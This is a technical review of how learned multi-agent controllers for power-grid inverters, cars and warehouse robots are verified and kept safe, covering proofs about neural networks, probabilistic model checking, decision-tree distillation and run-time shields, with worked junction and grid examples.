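# Safety and verification of learned multi-agent controllers in power grids, autonomous driving and robotics

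## Learned controllers that act together, and what it means to verify them

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses a device's actions based on what the device observes. Engineers produce the rule through training instead of writing it by hand. Researchers are building such controllers for devices that operate in groups, such as solar inverters along a power line, cars on a street or robots on a warehouse floor. Each device acts on the limited information it can sense or receive, but the outcome depends on what all of them do at once. A coordination failure occurs when the group causes harm even though every member behaves as its designers intended. Engineers try to find or prevent such failures through mathematical proof, built-in safeguards, simulation, hardware trials and the records of systems already in service. These methods differ considerably in what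 they can establish.

### Three devices

A rooftop solar panel feeds the local cable through an inverter, which converts direct current to alternating current. The inverter can also raise or lower the voltage nearby by injecting or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave each inverter its own learned controller. At every step the controller receives the loads, solar output and voltages of its region and returns a number that sets how much of the inverter's spare capacity to use. A positive number injects reactive power and a negative number absorbs it. The spare capacity is √(s² − p²), where s is the inverter's rating and p is the solar power passing through it, so little capacity is left when the sun is strong.

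The aim is to keep the voltage everywhere on the line between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. Heavy evening demand lowers the voltage, and solar export raises it. Every inverter affects the voltage at every point on the line, though the effect fades with distance, so two neighbours that each inject enough reactive power to correct a low voltage can together raise it too far. The usual alternative to a learned controller is droop control, a fixed rule that sets each inverter's reactive power as a piecewise-linear function of its local voltage.

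A car at a junction observes the road through its sensors and acts by steering, accelerating and braking. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) write the usual safety requirement as a minimum distance the car must keep from other objects at all times. The sensors show where another car is, but not what it will do next.

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes a warehouse floor as a network of locations. Each robot has a position, a heading, a goal and perhaps a load, and it can move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. With hundreds of robots on one floor, these few moves are enough to produce congestion, deadlocks and waves of stopped traffic.

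### The decision problem

The controller's rule is called a policy. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The learning program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts the network to increase the expected total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several controllers learn this way in a shared environment. Wang and colleagues gave all their inverters one common reward, which falls as voltages move away from the target and, to a lesser extent, as the inverters use more reactive power. This reward discourages voltage deviations but doesn't rule them out, so a policy that collects a high total may still let the voltage leave the band occasionally.

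Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out the problem in its standard form, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Its main parts are:

- the state s, meaning everything that bears on what happens next, such as all the positions and speeds on a road;
- an action aᵢ for each agent i, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the combination of what all n agents do at one moment;
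- the joint transition T(s, a, s′) = Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- an observation oᵢ for each agent, with a probability that depends on the new state and the joint action;
- a reward R(s, a) that the whole team shares.

No agent sees s. Each one has only its history hᵢ, the record of its own observations and actions, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. The team's joint policy is the product of the separate ones:

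π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Most of the safety problem arises because the transition T depends on all the agents' actions together, while in this product each agent chooses its own action without seeing what the others are choosing at the same moment.

Partial observation also makes good joint policies very hard to find. Amato counts 2 to the power 2ᴴ deterministic policies over H steps for an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations. That is 256 policies for three steps and 65,536 for four, and two such agents have about 4.3 billion joint policies over four steps. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best team policy grows doubly exponentially, so practical methods search for good policies instead of the best one.

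Central training with decentralised execution is the usual way to make the search easier. Amato calls it the most common approach, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of transport research, also ranks it as the dominant one. During training, the learning program may use information that no device will have later, such as the true state or the other agents' policies. One family of methods trains a "critic", an extra network that estimates how well the whole team is doing and guides changes to each agent's policy. The critic is not used in service, when each device runs its own policy on its own history. Any coordination the critic helped to produce remains only as compatible behaviour in the separate policies.

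Researchers use "decentralised" in different ways. In *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reserve the word for agents that do not communicate and call agents that exchange messages "distributed", but they note that many papers use the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters for safety. In the system of Wang and colleagues, each inverter chooses its own actions but receives measurements from its whole region through the network owner, so a broken data link would change what it does.

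### Teams, copies and strangers

Three arrangements go under the name of multi-agent control, and evidence about one does not carry over automatically to the others.

In a jointly trained team, the controllers learned together and each has adapted to the others. The simulated inverters are one example, and the warehouse robots in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) are another. The robots work in groups, with central coordination within each group but not across the whole floor.

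In a fleet of copies, every device runs the same learned controller. The copies may have trained together. Garg and colleagues describe methods in which identical agents share one network, learn in groups of a few dozen and then run in simulated groups of thousands. But a developer can also train one controller among simulated human drivers and install it in a thousand cars, without the copies ever interacting in training. In both cases, the copies have the same flaws, so the fleet is exposed to common-cause failure, in which many units fail together for one reason.

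In the last arrangement, no one designs the system as a whole. Controllers from different firms operate in the same space, but they are trained separately, have separate goals and cannot access each other's policies. Amato's shared reward R no longer applies, so each agent i needs its own reward Rᵢ.

Power grids do not yet use learned multi-agent controllers on any significant scale. Human dispatchers run the grids from control centres around the clock, as *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, and the automatic equipment on the lines mostly follows fixed rules such as droop control. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) still describes real-world deployment of learned grid controllers as limited. Wang and colleagues worked in simulation, with 6 to 38 agents.

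Warehouses already use many robots, but the decisions are largely made centrally. In mid-2025 Amazon announced its millionth robot and a learned model called DeepFleet, which was meant to coordinate the fleet's movements and cut travel time by 10%. AWS, the company's cloud business, now describes the model as doing so. In the research paper of the same name, a central coordinator assigns the tasks, and the models only predict where robots will go, based on fleet records. These predictions are intended as a basis for later work on routing and congestion. The best of four designs predicted the share of time that robots lose to each other's traffic with an error of 3.4% on seven warehouse floors it had not trained on. Neither the paper nor the announcements describe robots that each run a policy trained with MARL. Such teams remain in simulators, where *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) compares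 several training methods and reports difficulty in scaling them up.

Roads have the other two arrangements. A robotaxi operator installs one driving system, part of it learned, across its fleet, so its cars are nearly copies of one another. Where two operators serve the same city, their cars also encounter cars running a different driving system, and every fleet shares the road with human drivers. Jointly trained teams of cars are mainly a research subject.

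### Two cars at a junction

A very small example shows why groups need a different kind of check from single devices. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state it abstractly, and it translates easily to traffic. Two cars reach a junction on crossing paths. Each chooses 1 (go) or 0 (wait) at the same moment. Three of the four joint actions are safe:

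Safe = {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1)}

Only (1,1), where both cars go, ends in a collision. Suppose that (1,0), where only car 1 goes, is the best outcome, perhaps because car 1 has a queue behind it.

For car 1, "go" is safe if car 2 waits and unsafe if car 2 goes, so we can't say whether it is safe until car 2's choice is fixed. An inspector who must judge each car separately can be lenient and pass "go" because some choice by the other car makes it safe, or be strict and pass an action only if it is safe against every choice the other car might make.

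| Joint action (car 1, car 2) | Safe? | Lenient check of each car | Strict check of each car |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) both wait | yes | passes | passes |
| (1,0) only car 1 goes | yes | passes | fails |
| (0,1) only car 2 goes | yes | passes | fails |
| (1,1) both go | **no** | passes | fails |

The lenient check allows the collision. The strict check prevents it but permits neither car to move. No test applied to each car separately can avoid this dilemma, because separate permissions allow every combination of the permitted actions, so if car 1 may go and car 2 may go, both may go together. That is the only unsafe combination, so separate permissions are safe only if at least one car must always wait. Someone must decide for the pair which car waits. If car 2 commits to waiting, car 1 may go, and Adalat and colleagues use such commitments, which they call contracts, to recover coordinated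 actions.

If both cars run the same deterministic policy and the junction looks the same from either side, they take the same action, so the result is (0,0) or (1,1) and never the useful (1,0). Randomness only partly solves this. If each car goes independently with probability p, exactly one goes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most one half, reached at p = 1/2, where the cars collide a quarter of the time. Real traffic breaks the tie with priority rules such as giving way to the right, which work as long as each car can tell which has priority and both follow the same rule.

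### Verification, validation and what lies between them

A safety property states that something bad never happens. Garg and colleagues express this using a set S of acceptable states. A system that starts in S must remain in S at all later times. For robots that should keep apart, S contains the states in which every two robots are more than a minimum distance r apart. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as each robot reaching its goal. Two cars that wait at the junction forever satisfy the safety property but fail the liveness property.

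Verification means showing that a system meets a stated specification. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the simplest version, for a single trained policy, as a search. An engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and the policy fails if any input in X produces an output in Y. For example, X could contain the noisy sensor readings a robot might receive when an obstacle is straight ahead, and Y could be the command to drive forward. The search would then show whether that noise could make the robot drive into the obstacle. Harder versions follow the policy and its surroundings through many steps, because small errors that are harmless individually can add up.

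Marzari and colleagues propose that a team fails if at least one agent's own policy can produce an unsafe output. They leave open when checking each agent separately is enough to establish that the whole team is safe. It is not enough in the junction example. Including "go" in Y gives the strict inspector and leaving it out gives the lenient one, but neither verdict matches the true safe set.

How many agents must be verified together depends on the property. According to Garg and colleagues, engineers can verify that robots avoid fixed obstacles one robot at a time, but to verify that robots avoid each other they must consider pairs or small groups, and even checking every pair may miss a conflict among three. The wording of a property doesn't reliably show how many agents it involves. For example, "The voltage at this house stays between 0.95 and 1.05" mentions only one house, but every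 inverter on the line affects that voltage.

Validation checks whether the specification and the model of the world used in the proof or simulation match the system's real use. A system can pass verification and fail validation because the proof covers only the system as specified and modelled. The mismatch can lie in the specification, the model of the environment, or the assumed behaviour of the other agents.

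A specification may leave out something that matters. For example, a minimum distance chosen for empty robots may be too short once they carry shelves that overhang their sides. A specification may also be weaker than it sounds. Much of the safe reinforcement learning research that Kushwaha and colleagues survey limits the expected total of some cost, and a policy can meet such a limit while occasionally doing what the cost was meant to discourage. A limit that must hold at every step is stricter and, as they note, harder to learn to satisfy.

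A model of the environment can be wrong even when engineers have tuned it carefully. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports on a single learned controller for a plant with combined heat and power units and energy storage. Over 90 days in a calibrated simulator, its operating cost was 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the existing rule-based control. Over three days in the real plant, its operating cost was 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 for the rule-based control. The study also measures security of supply in kelvins, where lower is better. The learned controller went from 0.9 in simulation to 3.5 in the plant, while the rule-based control stayed at 1.1. Three days is a short trial, and the study compared performance rather than testing a proven property. But a proof about the controller's behaviour over time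 would also have had to rely on a model of the same plant.

The remaining gap arises only in groups. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so replacing them can change the results of its actions even if the physics stays the same. Suppose two teams of cars are trained separately, and at a junction the northbound car always goes first in one team, while the eastbound car always goes first in the other. An engineer could prove that each team is safe on its own. But if a northbound car from the first team meets an eastbound car from the second, both will go and they could collide.

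Learned controllers can fail even when the other agents are familiar. Garg and colleagues cite two studies in which collision-avoidance policies had no failures in tests with few agents but failed in more than 3% of cases with more agents (8 in one study and 20 in the other). Lost messages can have a similar effect. In Sun and colleagues' warehouse system, a predictor fills in missing information about other robots when communication drops out, and a separate safety filter corrects any resulting commands that would break a constraint. The system operated safely in the scenarios they simulated. A proof that assumed every message arrives would not cover periods when a robot relies on predicted information about its neighbours.

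## Mathematical proofs about trained controllers

After training, a controller's neural network is a fixed function from observations to actions, so engineers can analyse it mathematically without running the device. A successful proof covers every input in a chosen range, including inputs that no one tested. Tools for checking a single decision by a single network are fairly mature. Proofs are much harder when they must cover a controller's behaviour over time, and harder still when several controllers act together.

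### One decision of one network

Marzari and colleagues describe two ways to check whether any input in a set X makes a network produce an output in a forbidden set Y. The first is to search X for such an input, which gives the engineer a concrete failure to study if the search succeeds. The second is to calculate bounds on the network's possible outputs for inputs in X and compare those bounds with Y.

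Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For a single step, the network is:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂)

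Suppose z is a speed command and the engineer forbids values above 0.75. Bound propagation replaces each number with an interval and works through the network layer by layer:

- x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so y₁ lies between 0 and 1.
- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so y₂ lies between 0 and 2.
- y₁ − y₂ lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 1 − 0 = 1, so z lies between 0 and 1.

The last interval includes forbidden values, but the network can never produce them. Because y₂ is never smaller than y₁, z is always 0. For example, y₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and then y₂ is also 1. The interval is too wide because the calculation treats y₁ and y₂ as if they could vary independently.

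The calculated interval is an over-approximation, written R(X). It contains every output that the network can produce from X, and perhaps some that it can't. Comparing it with Y gives one of three results:

- If R(X) and Y do not overlap, no input in X produces a forbidden output. This proves the property.
- If R(X) lies entirely inside Y, every input in X produces a forbidden output.
- If R(X) lies partly inside Y, the result is inconclusive.

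Under the formal definition in Marzari and colleagues' survey, a violation occurs only when R(X) lies entirely inside Y. A network with no violation in this sense may still be unsafe, because R(X) can partly overlap Y, and the overlap could contain outputs the network can actually produce.

The usual remedy for an inconclusive result is to cut X into smaller boxes and repeat the calculation in each. In the example, if x₁ is at least 0.5, then y₁ is at most 0.5 and y₂ is at least 0.5, so z is 0. Cutting the other half at x₂ = 0.5 gives two boxes, and the upper bound on z is 0.5 in both. So z stays below 0.75 in all three boxes, which proves the property.

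### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. If an engineer fixes which units are on, the network becomes linear, and a computer can check it quickly. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is 8 for the example and more than 10¹⁵ for 50 units. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

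Marzari and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with showing that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The problem is this hard because ReLU networks can calculate logical formulas. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − a means "not a", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) means "a or b or c", because it equals 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. The sum of many such clauses reaches its maximum only if every clause is true. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, the network can also calculate ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a), which equals ½ only when a is exactly 0 or 1. Y can then be chosen so that finding an input with an output in Y means finding values that make the whole formula true. Deciding whether such values exist is the standard example of a problem with no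 known fast solution.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many trained networks are easier to check. In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues report, tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. The gap was larger for mapping every unsafe input than for finding one. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. All these results are for single controllers.

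### Many steps and several agents

An engineer needs a model of the environment to find out what happens after the first decision. The controller may also have memory, as a recurrent network does. It carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next, so its action depends on what it observed earlier.

Hosseini and colleagues model all the agents and the environment with one set of equations. At each step, every agent uses its own observation and hidden state to calculate an action and a new hidden state. The joint action then determines which states the environment may enter next. Wind, for example, can make several next states possible, and a proof must cover all of them. The equations must be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks already are. The researchers replaced curved functions in the environment with straight segments, so their proofs apply to this approximate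 environment.

The properties are written in linear temporal logic, which combines inequalities about the state with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A bounded property, such as "no collision in the next ten steps", covers a fixed number of steps. An unbounded property, such as "no collision ever", has no time limit.

Bounded properties are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always reach the correct answer given enough time. The system's behaviour over t steps can be written as a finite list of linear inequalities and on-off choices, whose length grows in proportion to t. Unbounded properties are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. A recurrent network that stores exact numbers can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will reach a given state. The longer version of *LTL Verification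 of Memoryful Neural Agents* proves undecidability even for a single recurrent agent that observes everything.

Hosseini and colleagues combine three techniques, which the small network can illustrate once it has a memory. Let its output at step t be

z⟨t⟩ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z⟨t−1⟩), with z⟨0⟩ = 0,

where the inputs may take new values between 0 and 1 at every step.

Bound propagation through time is a fast method that repeats the interval calculation at each step, starting from the previous step's interval. The intervals still allow y₁ − y₂ to be as large as 1, so the upper bound on z is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The true value of z remains 0, so the error grows with each step. The method can therefore prove that z is at most 2 after two steps but not after three.

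The mixed-integer encoding is exact. It represents each ReLU unit y = ReLU(x) with an extra variable δ, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and with four linear inequalities:

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ

Here M exceeds the absolute value of every possible x. The inequalities force y to equal x when δ is 1 and 0 when δ is 0. The program writes these inequalities for every unit at every step and links each step to the one before. A solver then looks for the largest z that satisfies them all. For the small network it finds 0, so the property also holds at three steps.

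The many on-off choices make this search slow, so the researchers first use the quickly computed intervals to settle as many choices as possible. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the unit for y₂ is always on and needs no variable.

Inductive invariants can sometimes prove an unbounded property. An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is always safe. In the example, the states with z = 0 form such a set, because z starts at 0 and, whenever it is 0, it is still 0 at the next step for any inputs. This proves that z never exceeds 2, without unrolling. One way to find an invariant is to begin with the starting states and keep adding states reachable from them until no new ones appear. The search may never finish, which leaves the result unknown.

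The researchers ran their tests on a workstation and allowed up to 10,000 seconds per property. In a single-agent task where a controller balances a pole on a cart, they proved that one policy would keep the pole upright indefinitely. That policy had two recurrent layers of 16 units each, and the proof took less than 12 seconds for each of four angle limits. For a policy with a single layer of 32 units, verification timed out on two of the four limits.

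In their multi-agent task, teams of 2 and 4 agents were meant to spread out over the same number of landmarks. Each agent used a network with two recurrent layers of 8 units. The two properties they checked concerned only the first agent. One stated that it reaches a landmark and stays there, and the other that it keeps returning to a landmark. The properties covered up to 9 steps, and verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

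As printed in the paper, the first formula means that the agent keeps returning to a landmark, and the second means that it stays at one. The paper reports that the first is false and the second is true. These results contradict each other, because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the first formula. The two formulas are probably swapped in the paper, in which case the agent kept returning to a landmark but did not stay.

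Neither property concerned collisions between agents, although avoiding them is part of the task. The method can express such a property because the state includes every agent's position, but the published tests provide no evidence about how long proving it would take.

### Checking a team one agent at a time

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) avoid the joint problem by giving each agent its own rule. As in the survey, the team fails if any agent breaks its rule, so they rate the team by its worst agent. The checks can run in parallel, and the paper states that splitting the problem this way does not make the check stricter than necessary.

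The method estimates how often an agent breaks its rule instead of proving that it never does. In a given situation, the agent's action depends on its hidden state, and many possible hidden states could never arise from a real history. The researchers therefore train a classifier to recognise realistic hidden states, using states recorded during the agent's training. They sample hidden states at random, discard the unrealistic ones and count how many of the rest lead the agent to break its rule. Estimating this share to within ε with probability 1 − δ requires N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples. A margin of 2 percentage points with 99.95% confidence takes about 10,400 samples, but a margin of 0.01 points would take over 400 million, so the method is poorly suited to very rare failures.

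In a test where two agents must push a box together, the estimated violation rates were 1.18% on a 10-by-10 grid and 1.73% on a 20-by-20 grid. The error margins were 1.76 and 2.12 percentage points, so the true rates could be zero or more than twice the estimates. The calculations took less than a tenth of a second. An exact method that the researchers adapted for comparison exceeded its 45-minute limit even with a single agent on a 16-by-16 grid.

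The box task suits separate checks. When both agents stand in front of the box, the only acceptable joint action is for both to push, so each agent's rule is "push". Separate checks give the exact answer whenever the safe joint actions are exactly the combinations of actions from a list of allowed actions for each agent. The safe joint actions at the junction do not have this form, so the claim of no added conservatism does not hold for teams in general.

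Given a priority rule such as giving way to the right, an engineer could check separately that each network obeys it. Together, the two proofs would rule out a collision as long as both cars detect each other correctly. Without such a rule, the engineer can treat the two networks as one larger network that outputs both actions, and check that it never outputs "both go". This joint check gives the right answer but has to handle the units of both networks at once.

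Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough, and they also ask how to account for coordination stored in the agents' hidden states. For example, two cars might learn to take turns, with each car storing whose turn it is in its memory. Each car would go in some realistic memory states, so checking the cars separately could not rule out both going at once. Only a joint analysis could show that those memory states never occur together.

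### Calculating the probability of a joint failure

Machines break down and trains are delayed at random, so it is often useful to know how likely a failure is. Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of a specified event from a model that lists the states a system can reach and the probability of each move between them. The calculation covers every possible sequence of events in the model, including rare ones that a simulation might miss.

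Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, apply model checking to jointly trained networks. Their program begins at a starting state, gets each network's action and combines these into a joint action. Because the networks' choices are fixed, it adds only the states that this joint action can lead to, then repeats the process for each new state.

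One test was a simulated factory in which four machines, each with its own controller, had to complete two jobs. The full model had about 10 million states and 2 billion transitions, and a standard model checker ran out of memory. Under the trained policies, the program needed only 11,479 states to calculate a 0.22 probability that two machines would work on the same job at once. The probability of finishing all the jobs was 0.58, but the researchers note that they were not trying to train the best possible policies. The test still shows that the method can find a coordination failure and calculate its probability.

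The method requires an engineer to write a complete model of the environment with a finite number of states, and the agents' observations must together reveal the full state. The result applies only to the chosen starting state. The computing resources needed grow exponentially with the number of agents. In a task where neighbours share forks at a table, the program handled 18 agents but not 19.

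Many more agents can be checked when they take turns, because the program consults only one network at each step. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) checked more than 100 agents in a very simple game. Taking turns also removes the problem of choosing simultaneously, since each agent can see what the last one did. But taking turns doesn't guarantee safety. Three agents collecting coins on a 4-by-4 grid, each with its own reward, had a 36% probability of colliding.

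### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, check a simpler copy of each policy. Their simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange short coded messages and try to capture three fixed targets within 200 steps. The researchers recorded 100,000 decisions by the trained networks and fitted a decision tree for each drone to imitate them, a process called distillation. A tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance, and a model checker can process these easily. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of cases set aside for testing.

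Even with trees, the model of a whole team was too large, so the researchers modelled two drones at a time and represented the others by their average behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs. They then added up the collision probabilities of all the pairs, of which there are 10 in a team of 5 and 21 in a team of 7. The sum is an upper limit on the team's collision probability if the figure for each pair is correct.

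The five-drone team met 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The two it failed were targets for capturing everything in time and for dividing up roles. The calculated collision probability was 0.3% per episode, below the limit of 1%. A collision in this model means two drones occupy the same cell, so the definition doesn't cover drones that pass through each other by swapping neighbouring cells. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

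These figures describe the trees, and the drones would fly with the networks. Farooq and Iqbal give a formula that connects the two. If a tree disagrees with its network in a share ε of decisions and an episode has H steps, then

network's failure probability ≤ tree's failure probability + H × ε

With their numbers, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing, as they acknowledge. For the limit to be below 1%, the tree and the network would have to disagree in less than 0.0035% of decisions.

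The researchers instead ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. The trees and networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the safety properties they compared. This is good evidence that the trees are a fair summary of the networks in these conditions, but it is statistical evidence from simulation, and the 0.2% figure doesn't depend on the trees. The trees mainly give engineers a readable version of the policy and a model they can check again with different starting positions.

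The calculation for the trees is also an estimate, because it relies on the average behaviour of the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal put the error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs. They write that the total would remain well below the 1% limit, but this error alone exceeds it. With five drones, the same worst-case error per pair would raise the total from 0.3% to 1.1%. They do not claim that their limits are conservative, but propose making them so by replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges.

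### Verifying a plan before training

Verification can also come before learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that uses a simplified model to determine what the agents may do, then lets them learn within those limits. In the paper's example, two robots patrol six rooms of a simulated nuclear plant. They must visit every room three times without draining their batteries, and one room has enough radiation to damage them.

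The simplified model records which room each robot is in, how often the robots have visited each room, and the battery use and radiation risk of each move. It leaves out the details of how the robots travel and assumes the longest route when calculating battery use. A model checker searched this model for a plan that would complete the patrol with probability at least 0.8, keep enough battery charge and limit the risk of radiation damage to 0.20. The plan gave each robot two rooms of its own and two shared rooms. The robots then trained for 200 episodes in a more detailed simulator, where they could choose only actions that fitted the plan.

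The robots that trained under these limits never exceeded the permitted risk and soon learned to save enough battery. Robots trained without the limits needed more than 150 episodes to complete the patrol consistently. Their final policy had a lower radiation risk than the constrained one, but it did not meet the battery requirement.

The guarantee applies to the simplified model, and Riley and colleagues warn that it may not hold if that model omits something important. For example, their model contains no corridors in which two robots could meet, so the plan does not guarantee that robots will avoid collisions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2023) extends the approach to three navigation case studies. One addition lets the agents reuse earlier learning when the first model proves inaccurate, and another updates the constraints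 during operation when the environment changes.

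## Run-time shields that block unsafe actions

A proof about a trained network applies only to that network, so engineers must repeat it after every round of retraining. A shield is a separate component that checks each action at run time and blocks or replaces any that could break a safety property. The shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it also holds during training, when the policy is still trying bad actions.

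### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to MARL and explain the construction with two robots in a row of six cells. Each robot can move left, move right or stay. Let d be the blue robot's cell number minus the orange robot's, so d is −1 when blue stands immediately to the left of orange. The shield takes five steps to build:

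1. The engineer writes the safety property in temporal logic. Here d must never be 0 and, whenever d is −1, the joint action (blue, orange) must not be (stay, left), (right, left) or (right, stay). A mirror-image clause covers d = 1. The action (right, left) would make the robots swap cells, a case that Farooq and Iqbal's definition of a collision left out.
2. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the distance and the joint action at each step and enters a bad state as soon as the robots break the rule.
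3. The program combines this automaton with a model of how each joint action changes d. The model can leave out goals and rewards, because they don't affect safety.
4. The result is a safety game with two players. The environment presents a situation, the team answers with a joint action, and the team loses if the automaton ever enters a bad state. The program finds every state from which the team can avoid losing forever.
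5. In service, the shield allows only joint actions that keep the system within those states.

The fourth step matters because an action can be harmful even if it does not appear in the rule. When d is −2, the formula does not forbid any particular joint action, but the shield blocks (right, left) because it would move both robots into the cell between them, making d = 0.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program solves the game by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. The program adds every state in which each available action could lead to a state already in the set, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region.

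Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and can change its speed, measured in cells per step, by at most 1 at each step. At speed 3 with two free cells, the car can slow to 2 and move through both cells, but at the next step it can slow only to 1, so it hits the obstacle. The original state is therefore already unsafe, even though braking delays the collision by one step. With three free cells, the car can move two cells, then one, then stop. In general, a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells to stop in time. At speed 3 with five free cells, the shield blocks "keep speed", which would leave two cells at speed 3, and allows "slow down", which would leave three cells at speed 2.

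A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, which Koenighofer and colleagues call pre-shielding, or it can let the policy propose an action and replace it if it is unsafe, which they call post-shielding. Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing learning program, but it can slow learning if the program credits the reward to the action the policy proposed instead of the one the device took.

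### Central and factored shields

A central shield monitors the whole state and every agent's proposed action. The shield built by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues changes as few agents' actions as possible. For example, if two neighbouring robots propose (stay, left), it substitutes (stay, stay) and gives the second robot a penalty to learn from.

The researchers tested the shield on four grid maps with two robots each. The robots never collided, and on three of the maps they earned higher rewards than without a shield. The researchers also tried the usual alternative of raising the penalty for collisions. With one simple learning method, higher penalties did not prevent every collision, and on two maps the robots avoided the penalty by no longer trying to reach their targets.

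However, the program could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on these maps. Factored shields each cover part of the map. In the row of six cells, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. A robot in cell 4 can move to cell 3 only if both shields allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. The researchers used this method to train teams of four agents on two navigation tasks. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded teams had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other, while the shielded teams had none.

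The borders between areas can make robots less efficient. On one map, robots with factored shields earned an average reward of 38, compared with 74 under a central shield. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) found that robots get stuck at borders because neighbouring shields do not share information and so reject safe moves. Their shields merge when robots come close together. But in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out that these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee that the robots will stay safe indefinitely.

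### Local shields that need no communication

A central shield needs every agent's proposed action before any agent can act, which is often impractical for cars or drones. The simplest local shield applies the strict check from the junction example, which allows each car only to wait.

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) avoid this deadlock by computing a central shield in advance and compiling it into one local shield per agent. They require the local shields to be "Cartesian", meaning that every combination of locally allowed actions is safe, and "unambiguous", meaning that each shield can work out its own next state without knowing what the other agents did.

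The program starts from one safe joint action and tries to add other actions one at a time. At the junction it might start from (1,0), which allows car 1 only to go and car 2 only to wait. Letting car 1 wait as well adds the combination (0,0), which is safe, so the program accepts it. Letting car 2 go would add (1,1), where both cars go, so the program rejects it. Car 1 can now go or wait but car 2 must wait, so car 1 effectively has the right of way. If the program had started from (0,1), car 2 would have it instead. The starting action and the order in which the program tries additions are arbitrary, so it may give priority to the wrong car.

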